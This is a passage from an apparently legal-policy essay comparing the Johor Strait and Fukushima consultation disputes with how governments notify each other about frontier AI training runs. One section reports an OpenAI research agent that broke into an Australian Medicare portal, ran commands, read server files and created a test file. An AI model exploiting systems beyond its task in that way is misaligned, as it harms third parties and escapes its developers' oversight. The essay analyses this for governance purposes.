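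Singapore's best practical argument was that stopping the filling for a few months would achieve little, because Malaysia's predictions concerned the finished shape of the coast, most of which was already in place. But if the shape caused the damage, Malaysia mainly needed Singapore to remain able to change it. The order protected that ability by requiring the governments to ensure that filling Area D during the study did not prevent Singapore from honouring its commitments to the judges.

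The order gave both governments something they wanted. The ministry's *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal* welcomed the order, which matched Singapore's offers and allowed all the reclamation to continue. Malaysia had proposed a joint study with international experts, but the day after the order, Malaysiakini's *Stop reclamation pending arbitration, Dr M tells S'pore* (2003) reported that the government was still asking for the works to stop.

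The interim report on Area D was meant as a safeguard, but it came later than the judges had intended. The governments did not send it to the tribunals until 24 September 2004, two weeks before the original deadline for the whole study. So for most of the year, Malaysia seems to have depended on Singapore's restraint and on exchanges between Singaporean and Malaysian officials.

### What the experts found

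The two governments jointly appointed the experts and hired a consultancy, DHI Water and Environment, to carry out detailed studies. Both governments received the final report on 5 November 2004. Lim (2005) writes in *Reclamation works*, a report in Singapore's *Straits Times*, that a panel of four international engineers unanimously found no major changes to the environment, in line with Singapore's own studies.

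That was a serious setback for Malaysia's wider claims, but the experts still recommended changes to the shoreline of Area D. They concluded that one of these changes would widen a shipping channel and slow the currents there. A project can make the water run too fast past a particular jetty even if it has no major effect on the strait as a whole. Malaysia had more success with these local problems than with its general case against the reclamation.

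### The settlement of 2005

On 26 April 2005, the governments signed a settlement based on the experts' recommendations. Singapore agreed to cut a "bite" into the planned shoreline of Area D and add a projecting "nose". It would dredge the bite to keep it 12 metres below chart datum, the low-water reference level for depths on nautical charts. It would also streamline Changi Finger, a projection near the channel, and replace the temporary sheet piles on the eastern side of Area D with the permanent facing within 70 months. Singapore would give priority to the section at the bite, because the experts expected the work there to widen Calder Harbour Channel and ease the currents in Kuala Johor.

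Singapore agreed to pay S$300,000 to protect the Malaysian jetty at Tanjung Belungkor from scour, the wearing away of the seabed around its supports. Malaysia would pay for similar work at another jetty, Pularek. Singapore would also pay RM 374,400 for Malaysian fishermen's losses, enough for 72 people at the agreed rate of RM 5,200 each. India Environment Portal's *Amicably settled* (2005) gives the fishermen's total as US$98,410.

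An existing joint committee on the environment became responsible for exchanging information and monitoring water quality, ecology and the shape of the seabed and shore, and it could address harmful effects if necessary. A Malaysian official would co-chair a separate port meeting when it dealt with navigation in the strait. These bodies gave Malaysia regular access to information it had spent 2002 requesting by diplomatic note, although the settlement required both sides to keep it confidential.

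The settlement ended the case. At the governments' request, the arbitrators attached its text to a final award on 1 September 2005, so the terms bound both governments as an award as well as an agreement.

### Why Malaysia had influence

Malaysia could start a case alone because both countries had joined the convention and neither had chosen another procedure, which the convention treated as accepting arbitration. Singapore objected that the two sides had not negotiated enough, but ITLOS found that the arbitrators would probably have jurisdiction. Without this route, Malaysia would have had only its diplomatic notes, which had not secured even a meeting in 2002. The pending case also gave both governments a reason to settle after the experts reported. Singapore still faced a possible ruling that it should have assessed the project's effects and consulted Malaysia earlier, while Malaysia would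 have had to prove serious harm against a unanimous report from a panel it had helped appoint.

After the joint study, Singapore could hardly dismiss the recommendations as a laundry list, as it had Malaysia's complaints, because they came from a panel it had helped set up. Malaysia, in turn, could no longer rely on its earlier predictions. Shared facts can therefore weaken an affected state's case as well as strengthen it. The panel's instruction to propose measures mattered at least as much as its instruction to study effects. If it had been asked only whether the reclamation caused serious harm, it might have answered no and left Malaysia with nothing. A joint expert group for an AI model would carry the same risk if it were asked only about serious harm.

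Singapore could also still change the works. The disputed edge of Area D was a line of removable steel piles, and the permanent facing was not due for years. Singapore had already revised its plans for Pulau Ubin in January 2002 to protect mudflats at Chek Jawa. Crawford cited this decision against Singapore, saying that "the environment apparently has a nationality". If Singapore had already filled Area D and faced it with stone, following the same recommendation would have required demolition.

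The remedies cost little compared with the project. The two cash payments totalled less than half a million Singapore dollars, under 0.01% of the S$5.8 billion in contracts. The settlement does not give the cost of the redesign, the dredging or the changes to Changi Finger, which must have cost far more, but none of them prevented Singapore from completing either site. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what joint experts could achieve if they recommended cancelling a project or making a change that removed most of its value.

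### What Malaysia did not get

Malaysia did not get the suspension it had sought since 2002. Koh, who had led Singapore's side, said that reclamation would continue at both Tekong and Tuas (*Transcript of Press Conference by Professor Tommy Koh*, 2005). The design changes in the settlement all concerned the eastern project, where the experts had recommended them. No tribunal decided whether Singapore should have assessed the effects on Malaysia or consulted it before 2000, so Malaysia gained no precedent to use against future projects.

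The dispute over territory at Tuas also remained open. The settlement left maritime boundaries to friendly negotiations, but Malaysiakini reports that these produced no agreement. Malaysian officials accused Singapore of refusing to negotiate, and Singapore's High Commission replied that Malaysia had never proposed talks. In March 2019 the two governments agreed to set up a joint committee on the boundary off Tuas.

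## The Fukushima water release and outside monitoring in place of consent

When other governments objected to Japan's plan to release treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, Japan chose the reviewer itself, whereas a court had made Malaysia and Singapore appoint their experts together. Japan asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards, to check the plan, and began the release in August 2023 although China remained firmly opposed. Foreign governments have since obtained a lot of data and the chance to take their own samples, but Japan has kept the disposal method it chose in 2021.

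### How Japan chose the sea

The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut off cooling at the plant, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Groundwater and rain still enter the damaged buildings and pick up radioactive material. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), treats this water with a filtering system called ALPS, which removes most of the radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. No existing industrial process can extract tritium from so much water at such low concentrations. By 2023 the site had more than a thousand tanks for storing the water.

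The IAEA described the search for a way to deal with the water in its July 2023 report, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduced in its *Report on the dialogues between the Government of Japan and the PIF* (Pacific Islands Forum, a regional organisation). One panel of outside specialists started work in December 2013, after an IAEA mission advised that "all options should be examined". A second panel compared five methods in detail and reported in February 2020 that the most practical were to release the water as vapour or into the sea. It preferred the sea, partly because nuclear plants around the world already make such releases. After a 2018 mission, the IAEA had also urged Japan to decide quickly while "engaging all stakeholders", according to a later review published by the Japanese industry ministry, METI.

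The Japanese government decided on 13 April 2021 to release the water into the sea, despite strong opposition from the fishing industry, according to The Nation's *Japan Govt Decides Ocean Release of Fukushima N-Plant Water* (2021). It expected the release to start in about two years and continue for about thirty years. It limited the tritium to 1,500 becquerels per litre, one fortieth of the ordinary Japanese limit, and to 22 trillion becquerels a year. The IAEA understood these limits to reflect public concern as well as safety. They may be the most substantial concession in the affair, but Japan set them itself, and its worry about the reputation of its seafood explains them at least as well as foreign objections do.

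### What Japan offered before and after the decision

| What Japan offered or accepted | When |
|---|---|
| Briefings for embassies in Tokyo | From 2011, more than a hundred by 2023 |
| IAEA advice on the disposal studies | 2013, 2018 and April 2020 |
| *Japan chooses release into the sea* | *13 April 2021* |
| Briefings for Pacific island governments | From June 2021 |
| IAEA safety review of the plan | Agreed July 2021, report July 2023 |
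| Written answers and data for the Forum's experts | From March 2022 |
| High-level talks with each Forum member | February to July 2023 |
| Inspection by South Korean experts | May 2023 |
| IAEA staff at the plant during the releases | Promised by July 2023 |
| *First release, followed by China's seafood ban* | *24 August 2023* |
| Sampling by experts from other countries' laboratories | From October 2024 |

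When Japan announced the decision, it said it had already consulted. The Embassy of Japan in India's *Announcement of the Basic Policy on handling of the ALPS treated water* (2021) cites six years of expert study, IAEA reviews and "engagement with parties concerned". The embassy briefings partly support this claim, but they also covered the wider clean-up of the plant. Japan's list of briefings for Pacific governments starts on 9 June 2021, eight weeks after the decision, and the construction plan was already on the agenda.

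Japan's exchanges with the Pacific became more serious after protest. The Forum sent a high-level delegation to Japan, and the two sides agreed to intensify their political and scientific talks. Between February and July 2023, Japanese ministers, envoys and diplomats met representatives of all 18 Forum members. They brought a letter from the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and his assurance that Japan would never approve a release that endangered Pacific islanders. The last of these meetings was in Kiribati, the day before the IAEA published its report.

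After the 2021 decision, South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, told officials to consider bringing a case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. His successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, was less confrontational. Japan let South Korean experts inspect the plant in May 2023, and that July Yoon's government accepted that the release plan met international standards, though it kept an older ban on seafood from the Fukushima area.

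The timing matters because in Pulp Mills the judges expected a state of origin to share its impact assessment before deciding whether a project was environmentally acceptable. Japan told the Forum's experts that it had considered harm highly unlikely when it adopted the policy in 2021, and that later impact assessments had confirmed this. By this account, Japan chose to release the water into the sea before it had fully assessed the impact.

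Japan's best reply is that the 2021 policy was not a permit. Japan's nuclear regulator approved the detailed plan only on 10 May 2023, after several IAEA missions and a public comment period that drew 1,233 responses. Other governments could still influence the measurements, the safety equipment and the monitoring, but they could hardly reopen the choice of method by then. Uruguay's similar argument about its initial authorisations also failed, though under a treaty that does not bind Japan.

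Japan may not have owed these governments consultation under the customary rule, because its assessments had not confirmed a risk of significant harm abroad. TEPCO estimated that the most exposed people near the plant would receive at most 0.00004 millisieverts a year, against a public limit of 1 millisievert. The IAEA's standards set a much lower threshold for consultation. If a source could expose people in another country to radiation, the government or regulator must arrange exchanges of information and consultations with the affected state "as appropriate", a phrase that gives Japan wide discretion.

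### What the IAEA reviewed

Japan and the IAEA signed terms of reference on 8 July 2021 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Publication of the IAEA Comprehensive Report on the Safety Review*, 2023). The agency's task force consisted of IAEA staff and outside experts from eleven countries, including China, South Korea, Russia and the Marshall Islands. The outside experts served as individuals, so their membership did not commit their governments to the findings. The task force studied TEPCO's documents, questioned officials and made five review missions to Japan, while IAEA and other laboratories checked TEPCO's measurements.

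The IAEA's *Executive Summary* concludes that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and that the release would have a "negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". The UK Foreign Office's *IAEA Report on the Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge* (2023) welcomed the report as showing that the plan was safe.

The review improved some of the analysis. Pacific experts had worried about tritium that becomes part of organic matter and passes up the food chain. After discussions with the task force, TEPCO included this form of tritium in its assessment and tested the extreme assumption that all the tritium in seafood was in that form. The estimated doses to the public did not change.

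The IAEA also concluded that Japan had informed and consulted the parties affected by the release, at home and abroad. Its task force generally examined this subject from the April 2021 policy onward, although it welcomed earlier material when Japan supplied it. The conclusion is therefore good evidence about consultation in the two years before the release, but weak evidence about whether other governments had a say in the decision to discharge the water into the sea.

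### The dispute over alternatives

Critics complain that the IAEA never considered alternatives to releasing the water, while Japan, relying on a different review, replies that the agency did.

In April 2020, a year before the decision, the IAEA examined the Japanese panel's report. It found the recommendations "based on a sufficiently comprehensive analysis" and considered both release into the sea and release as vapour technically feasible. The agency was assessing Japan's comparison of the options and did not make its own. The narrower 2021–23 review tested the chosen method against safety standards and expressly did not assess whether other methods were feasible.

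The IAEA's review also left out justification, the principle that an activity creating radiation risks should do more good than harm. The IAEA explained that Japan had asked for the review after deciding on the release. It noted that Japan had followed a decision-making process but did not examine that process in detail. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote in the *Director General's Foreword* that the release was a national decision and that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement". In Tokyo he repeated this, but also told a Japanese minister that the report contained "all elements necessary for Japan to make a decision" on the next stage, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry association. Japan could therefore use the report to support the release politically, even though the IAEA had declined to endorse it.

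The Forum's experts pressed both points and asked whether the release brought Pacific countries some harm and no benefit. Japan answered that the standards concern the benefit to society as a whole, and that the activity to be justified was the entire clean-up of the plant. The IAEA's guidance supports that reading, since it applies justification to a whole practice rather than to each part. But Japan could give the same answer to any foreign state that bore some of the risk and received none of the benefit, so it does not resolve the objection that the release is unfair.

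The experts also proposed mixing the water into concrete for roads and bridges that people would rarely touch. Japan replied that the heat of mixing would evaporate some of the tritium, that salt in the water would weaken the concrete, and that the process would produce several million cubic metres of what Japanese law classes as radioactive waste. These reasons were specific enough for the other side to test, and they compare well with what Britain gave Mauritius over the Chagos fishing ban. But the recorded discussions of alternatives took place between February and June 2023, and Japan lists the panel's 2020 report among the documents it gave the experts in April 2023. The report had been public for three years, but a serious discussion of it with Pacific governments would have been much more useful before April 2021.

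### China's ban and the understanding of 2024

China responded to the first release by suspending all imports of Japanese seafood, and Russia later did the same. China had been buying more than a fifth of Japan's seafood exports, according to The Jakarta Post's *China to suspend imports of Japanese seafood amid diplomatic dispute* (2025).

Japan and China announced an understanding on 20 September 2024, after ten rounds of talks according to SeafoodSource's *Ending Fukushima-related ban, China agrees to allow Japanese seafood imports*. Each government published its own text. In *Shared Recognition between Japan and China* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan welcomes additional monitoring under the IAEA and ensures that interested countries can take part, with independent sampling and comparisons between laboratories. China undertakes to start adjusting its ban after the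 sampling, based on scientific evidence. *China and Japan Reach Agreement on Ocean Discharge of Fukushima Nuclear-Contaminated Water* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out the same exchange but opens by condemning the release as unilateral and irresponsible. Neither text obliges Japan to pause or reduce the releases or gives a date for lifting the ban.

Kishida described the deal as an exchange in which Japan had offered extra monitoring and China "in turn" would revisit its restrictions, according to Country News' *China and Japan reach agreement on nuclear wastewater*. This is fairly direct evidence that the ban helped to obtain the wider sampling. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman later told China Daily that China's "unwavering position" had strengthened international supervision.

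The claim is partly right. Japan had accepted IAEA monitoring before any ban. Laboratories from neighbouring states were already helping to check the results when only eight batches had gone into the sea, according to a statement Japan's delegate made to the agency's board, published by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. The understanding added a firmer promise that experts from other countries could take samples themselves. This matters to a government that does not trust the operator, because even an honest laboratory can get a misleading result if the operator chooses the sample.

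In September 2025, experts from laboratories in New Zealand, South Korea, Russia and Switzerland, as well as China, collected seawater near the plant, according to *Additional Measures under the IAEA framework* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Pacific governments had relied on talks and received visits, data and detailed answers. China used access to its market as leverage and also got access to the water, but neither it nor the Pacific governments could change the release.

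### After the sampling began

The new evidence mostly supported Japan. On 29 June 2025, China reopened its market to seafood from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures after its customs authority said that samples had "not shown abnormalities" (Fortune, 2025). The IAEA published the results of the September 2025 sampling on 28 October 2026. Ten laboratories had tested the same seawater and flounder, and their results nearly agreed, except for one Russian laboratory's outlying tritium measurement, according to 日本時事新聞's *処理水放出後の海水と魚、6か国とIAEAの分析値がほぼ一致 ロシアの1機関はトリチウムで外れ値* (2026). Shared measurements weakened the case of the government that had demanded them, as they had in the Johor Strait.

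By then the trade had stopped again. In November 2025, Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Within weeks China told Japan it would stop processing the registrations Japanese exporters needed, according to Adnkronos' *China to Suspend Japanese Fishery Imports Again* (2025). The Jakarta Post reports that China's stated reason was that the water needed more monitoring. But Asia News Network's *China halts imports of Japanese aquatic products* (2025) also quotes the Chinese foreign ministry on public anger over Takaichi's remarks.

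The monitoring had given China no obvious new reason for alarm, so the Taiwan dispute is the more likely cause of the renewed suspension. That makes trade pressure a poor substitute for a legal right to consultation. A state of origin has less reason to make concessions over a project if the other government may restore the penalty because of an unrelated dispute. Relations had not recovered a year later. Sputnik's *日媒：外交关系恶化冲击经济，“中国风险”再凸显* (2026), relaying a Japanese news agency, listed the suspension among the damage to business between the two countries.

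The ban also hurt people who had themselves opposed the release. In August 2026, the head of Japan's national fisheries federation said that its members still objected and that lost markets had not fully recovered, according to Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026). Nuclear-news' *Fukushima nuclear wastewater discharge marks three years amid concerns* (2026) reports that TEPCO had by then paid 96.7 billion yen on about 1,100 compensation claims. The release has become expensive for Japan, but Japan has so far continued it.

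The IAEA has kept staff at the plant, and its task force carried out five reviews between the first release and December 2025. Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes that the four reports published from these reviews found nothing inconsistent with safety standards. By 13 November 2026, TEPCO had completed 25 releases totalling about 196,000 tonnes, while about 1.22 million tonnes remained in the tanks, according to Xinhua's *Japan's cumulative release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater tops 190,000 tonnes* (2026). Japan can therefore still change how it handles later batches if the monitoring finds a problem, whereas Uruguay could not easily have changed a mill once it was built.

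## What governments now tell each other about AI projects

Japan began briefing Pacific island governments about the Fukushima water more than two years before the first release. No government is publicly known to have given comparable notice of an AI training run to another government. Most of the information about AI projects that crosses borders comes from companies. Governments talk to each other about AI, but what they have published concerns the technology in general, not particular projects.

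The table classifies the main arrangements by the terms lawyers apply to dams and factories. None of these arrangements requires a foreign state's consent for training.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | When | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warning to Australia | A company tells a foreign agency | Nearly three months after the breach | None |
| US–China AI dialogue | Each government tells the other | No link to any project | None so far |
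| US–China incident channel | Each government tells the other | Presumably once an incident has begun | Notification of incidents, if they use it |
| EU AI Act | A company tells the European Commission | Sometimes before training | Notification, but not by a state |
| British tests of American models | A company gives a foreign institute access | After training, often before release | Close to consultation, but voluntary |
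| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Governments and experts address all states | No link to any project | None |

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model, which lacked the safeguards usually built into public models, to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

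There it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent activity. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. By then 92 days had passed since the breach, 83 of them before OpenAI told Australia.

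Australia's own delay was short by comparison, but it shows how using the wrong channel can cause delay. A researcher who had found a flaw in a government server might reasonably have written to that address, but OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already exploited such a flaw.

Anthony Albanese said in New York on 24 September that both the delay and the manner of OpenAI's notice were unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He had complained that day to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By his account, the notice went from OpenAI to Services Australia, then to the national cyber security centre, the responsible minister and himself. That sequence includes no American official, and the US government does not seem to have passed on any warning.

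The email therefore does not count as notification in the sense used for transboundary projects. It came after the event and from a company, and the judges in Pulp Mills held that a company's information cannot replace a state's own notice. In an emergency, Article 17 of the 2001 Articles on Prevention requires the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected without delay and by the quickest means available. Even if that article covered AI, the United States could have passed on only what it knew, and a government does not automatically know what its companies know.

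A government that had chosen not to ask could less easily plead ignorance. Some American laws now require companies to report. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes a California law on "critical safety incidents" and a New York law that gives companies about 72 hours to report. But those reports go to American authorities, and neither law requires anyone to tell a foreign government.

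The breach also matters to the argument about training because it suggests that a foreign government may have something to fear from a model before its developer releases it. The agent was doing internal research for its developer when it entered another state's server. The breach was not shown to have happened during a training run, but OpenAI discovered it in a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the company evidently thought training runs were worth checking.

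The harm was small, however. Albanese later called the direct implications minor but warned that another incident could be more serious, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A claim under the rule on transboundary harm requires significant damage, or a risk of it, which Australia would have struggled to show from the breach alone.

Australia chose to place requirements on companies under its own law. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise developers for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review whose findings it did not publish. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia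 AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Another suggests a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

Under these measures, Canberra would probably have heard the news sooner. As announced, though, they cover incidents and model testing. They would not clearly require a company to tell Australia that it was about to start a training run in Texas, and they include no requests or requirements for the United States.

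### What the United States and China have written down

The United States and China, which host most frontier training, have moved toward regular contact during 2026. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The early emphasis was on a danger both governments faced from third parties, rather than the danger either posed to the other.

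Xi's visit to Washington that September produced a written text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its seventh item, on AI, commits the two sides only to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and to establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

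The American version is almost identical. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November rather than "in" November. Neither version mentions training, and neither gives a government the right to ask about a particular project or to receive an answer.

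The incident channel is the more practical of the two arrangements, but its scope is unclear. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. For example, an American AI agent might enter a Chinese hospital's network without its developer finding out for two months. The published texts do not settle whether Washington would have to report the intrusion, or how soon.

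Older agreements on nuclear dangers were much more exact. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted five months after Chernobyl, requires a government to report an accident that could send significant radiation across a border, and it lists what the report must contain. A 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date and the launch and impact areas. The other side could not forbid the launch. Rivals can therefore agree to give advance notice of sensitive projects, but the United States and China have not published an equivalent agreement for training runs.

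Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

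Even a written promise about military decisions would govern how armed forces use a system once they have it. A state could keep that promise without telling its rival anything about its next model. The dialogue might still develop into consultation if officials used it to raise particular projects and took the replies seriously. Officials may already say more in private than they publish. But a confidential exchange between two governments does little to establish a rule for other states, because they cannot adopt or object to a practice they do not know about.

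### Early notice to the European Commission

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring notice before training. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and so poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it, because they allocate computing power in advance. A company that had committed to a run far above the threshold could therefore owe the notice before the run began.

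The duty applies to foreign providers that place models on the European market, so an American company that sells in Europe must comply even if it trains its models in the United States. But a company that keeps a model out of Europe and uses it only for internal research will generally have nothing to report, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was such a model.

This is in substance a notification, and it comes earlier than most affected states receive one. It differs legally from the duty in the river cases because the company answers to a regulator and its home government takes no part. The notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but it does not have to assess the danger to Europeans or explain which alternatives the company considered. The Commission can later demand safeguards, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability on the European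 market or withdraw it. It cannot stop a training run in another country, and the company does not have to wait for a reply before starting one.

Other governments are writing similar thresholds into their own rules. GCSP reports that South Korean law and a Chinese standards framework both use a threshold of around 10²⁶ FLOP, and a draft bill in the US Congress aims at a comparable figure. The article treats this as convergence between rivals, which is fair for the choice of models. But each government is deciding which companies must answer to it, and all three could adopt the same threshold without sharing any of the reports they receive with each other.

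### Foreign testers and a voluntary system

Britain has obtained a closer look at American models through its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which works with developers under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them. The testers examined, among other things, whether the models could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biological work. Britain later signed memorandums of understanding with both companies.

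The British tests resemble consultation more than any other present arrangement does. Officials from another country study the model itself and tell the developer what they have found while it can still add safeguards or postpone the release. Malaysia got something similar in the Johor Strait only after going to court. The American institute also took part in the British tests, so the state of origin was involved.

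The tests began after the developers had trained the models, so they could not address any danger from the training. Britain had no right to insist on access, and a company could refuse it or release the model regardless of what the testers reported. Most governments have no testing arrangement with any frontier developer. The states with the least technical expertise, which may be the least able to protect themselves, also have the least to offer in return for access.

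The United States has also kept its system voluntary. GCSP describes an executive order of June 2026 that directs agencies to design a framework under which developers would give the American government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejects compulsory licensing. The 2001 Articles expect a state of origin to delay its official decision while it waits for foreign governments to reply, but without licensing there is no such decision to delay.

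### The United Nations and the argument over control

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, is to publish an annual assessment of research on AI's risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies and other groups. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and limited both bodies to non-military matters.

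A small country can use the Dialogue to express alarm about frontier training in general, but not to obtain a developer's risk assessment or require a reply from the government that hosts the developer. The panel's reports may eventually help such a country show that its fears are reasonable, which Malaysia had trouble doing in 2002. But the reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and the panel has no mandate to inspect a planned training run.

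The United States has opposed anything stronger. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the country totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, by contrast, supported discussions on creating an international body to govern AI within the UN framework. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

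The two positions are closer on the narrower question of foreign influence over domestic projects. China's initiative heavily emphasises national sovereignty, and its support for a world body has not included an offer to let other governments review Chinese training runs. The American statement did not reject all contact with foreign governments, as the agreement with China a year later confirms. A bilateral duty to inform and listen would leave the decision with the state of origin, so it is hard to call it centralised control, and an American lawyer could accept it while agreeing with everything Kratsios said.

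### Whether any state has claimed a right to be consulted

No state appears to have publicly claimed a legal right to be consulted about a particular training run abroad. Australia had the most obvious occasion to raise the subject, but its published complaints were to the company, about late notice of an incident. The EU relies on its own legislation, and Britain relies on agreements with developers.

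This makes it very hard to argue that a customary rule specific to AI already exists. In *North Sea Continental Shelf*, the International Court of Justice held that even frequent or habitual conduct does not create custom unless states believe the law requires it. The present arrangements show neither a general practice among states nor that belief. They consist mostly of companies dealing with governments, and the participants act out of commercial interest or political convenience, or because domestic law requires it.

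This silence does not prove that states have rejected such a right, though. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, a failure to react can count as acceptance only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Governments rarely know that a foreign company is about to begin a particular training run, and they cannot be taken to have waived consultation on a project that nobody told them about.

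The American statement of 2025 is also weak evidence against the duty. A state can avoid being bound by a rule if it objects while the rule is forming, but it must state the objection clearly and maintain it. A rejection of global governance does not clearly extend to one neighbour's request to another for information and talks. The United States would have a stronger defence if another government asked it for consultation and it replied that no such obligation existed.

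A state that claimed a right to advance notice of a training run today would therefore have to rely on the general duty to prevent transboundary harm, and answer the objection that this duty covers only physical or environmental damage. Even if the claim succeeded, there would be no established practice on how long before the run notice should arrive or what the developer should disclose.

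## What good faith would demand of a state that hosts a training run

A government can properly consult its neighbours only about a plan it has the power to change. Uruguay's officials could have refused permits for the mills near Fray Bentos. But if the American government invited foreign comments on a training run in Texas and learned of a serious danger from one of them, it might have no legal means of making the laboratory wait or take precautions.

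### The missing permission

No US federal statute requires a developer to get permission before training a model, and Congress has concentrated on what happens afterwards. In September 2026, senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

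*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so officials may already have considerable informal influence over releases.

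The European Union's AI Act can require notice of a large run before it starts, but not permission. China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude development that stays inside a laboratory. Chinese officials can probably stop a run by other means, but a foreign government cannot easily tell whether they would.

Authority over a model's release would come too late if thieves had already copied the weights, or if the model caused damage while in internal use, as in the Medicare breach. A government that wanted to consult about these dangers would need some authority over training or internal use.

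Under the 2001 Articles on Prevention, the state of origin must give itself that authority. The International Law Commission calls prior authorisation a "fundamental principle" and expects each state to find out whether dangerous activities are taking place on its territory. States may choose the form of authorisation and do not have to run a private company's operations, but they must create and apply a regulatory framework. A permit for the data centre alone would not be enough, because a major change to an existing activity also needs authorisation. The Commission's examples of such a change include the large-scale use of new technology, which could describe a much larger run or a new training method.

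The Articles do not bind states as a treaty would, but customary law weakens the argument that a government without a permit law has broken no rule. The Trail Smelter arbitration concerned fumes that drifted into the United States from a private Canadian smelter, and the arbitrators held that Canada had to see to it that the smelter behaved lawfully. The Pulp Mills judges likewise said that due diligence includes administrative control over private operators, and they did not accept Uruguay's domestic law as an excuse. Custom therefore seems to require effective control over dangerous private activity but lets each state choose the means. No court has held that the lack of a licensing law for AI is itself a breach.

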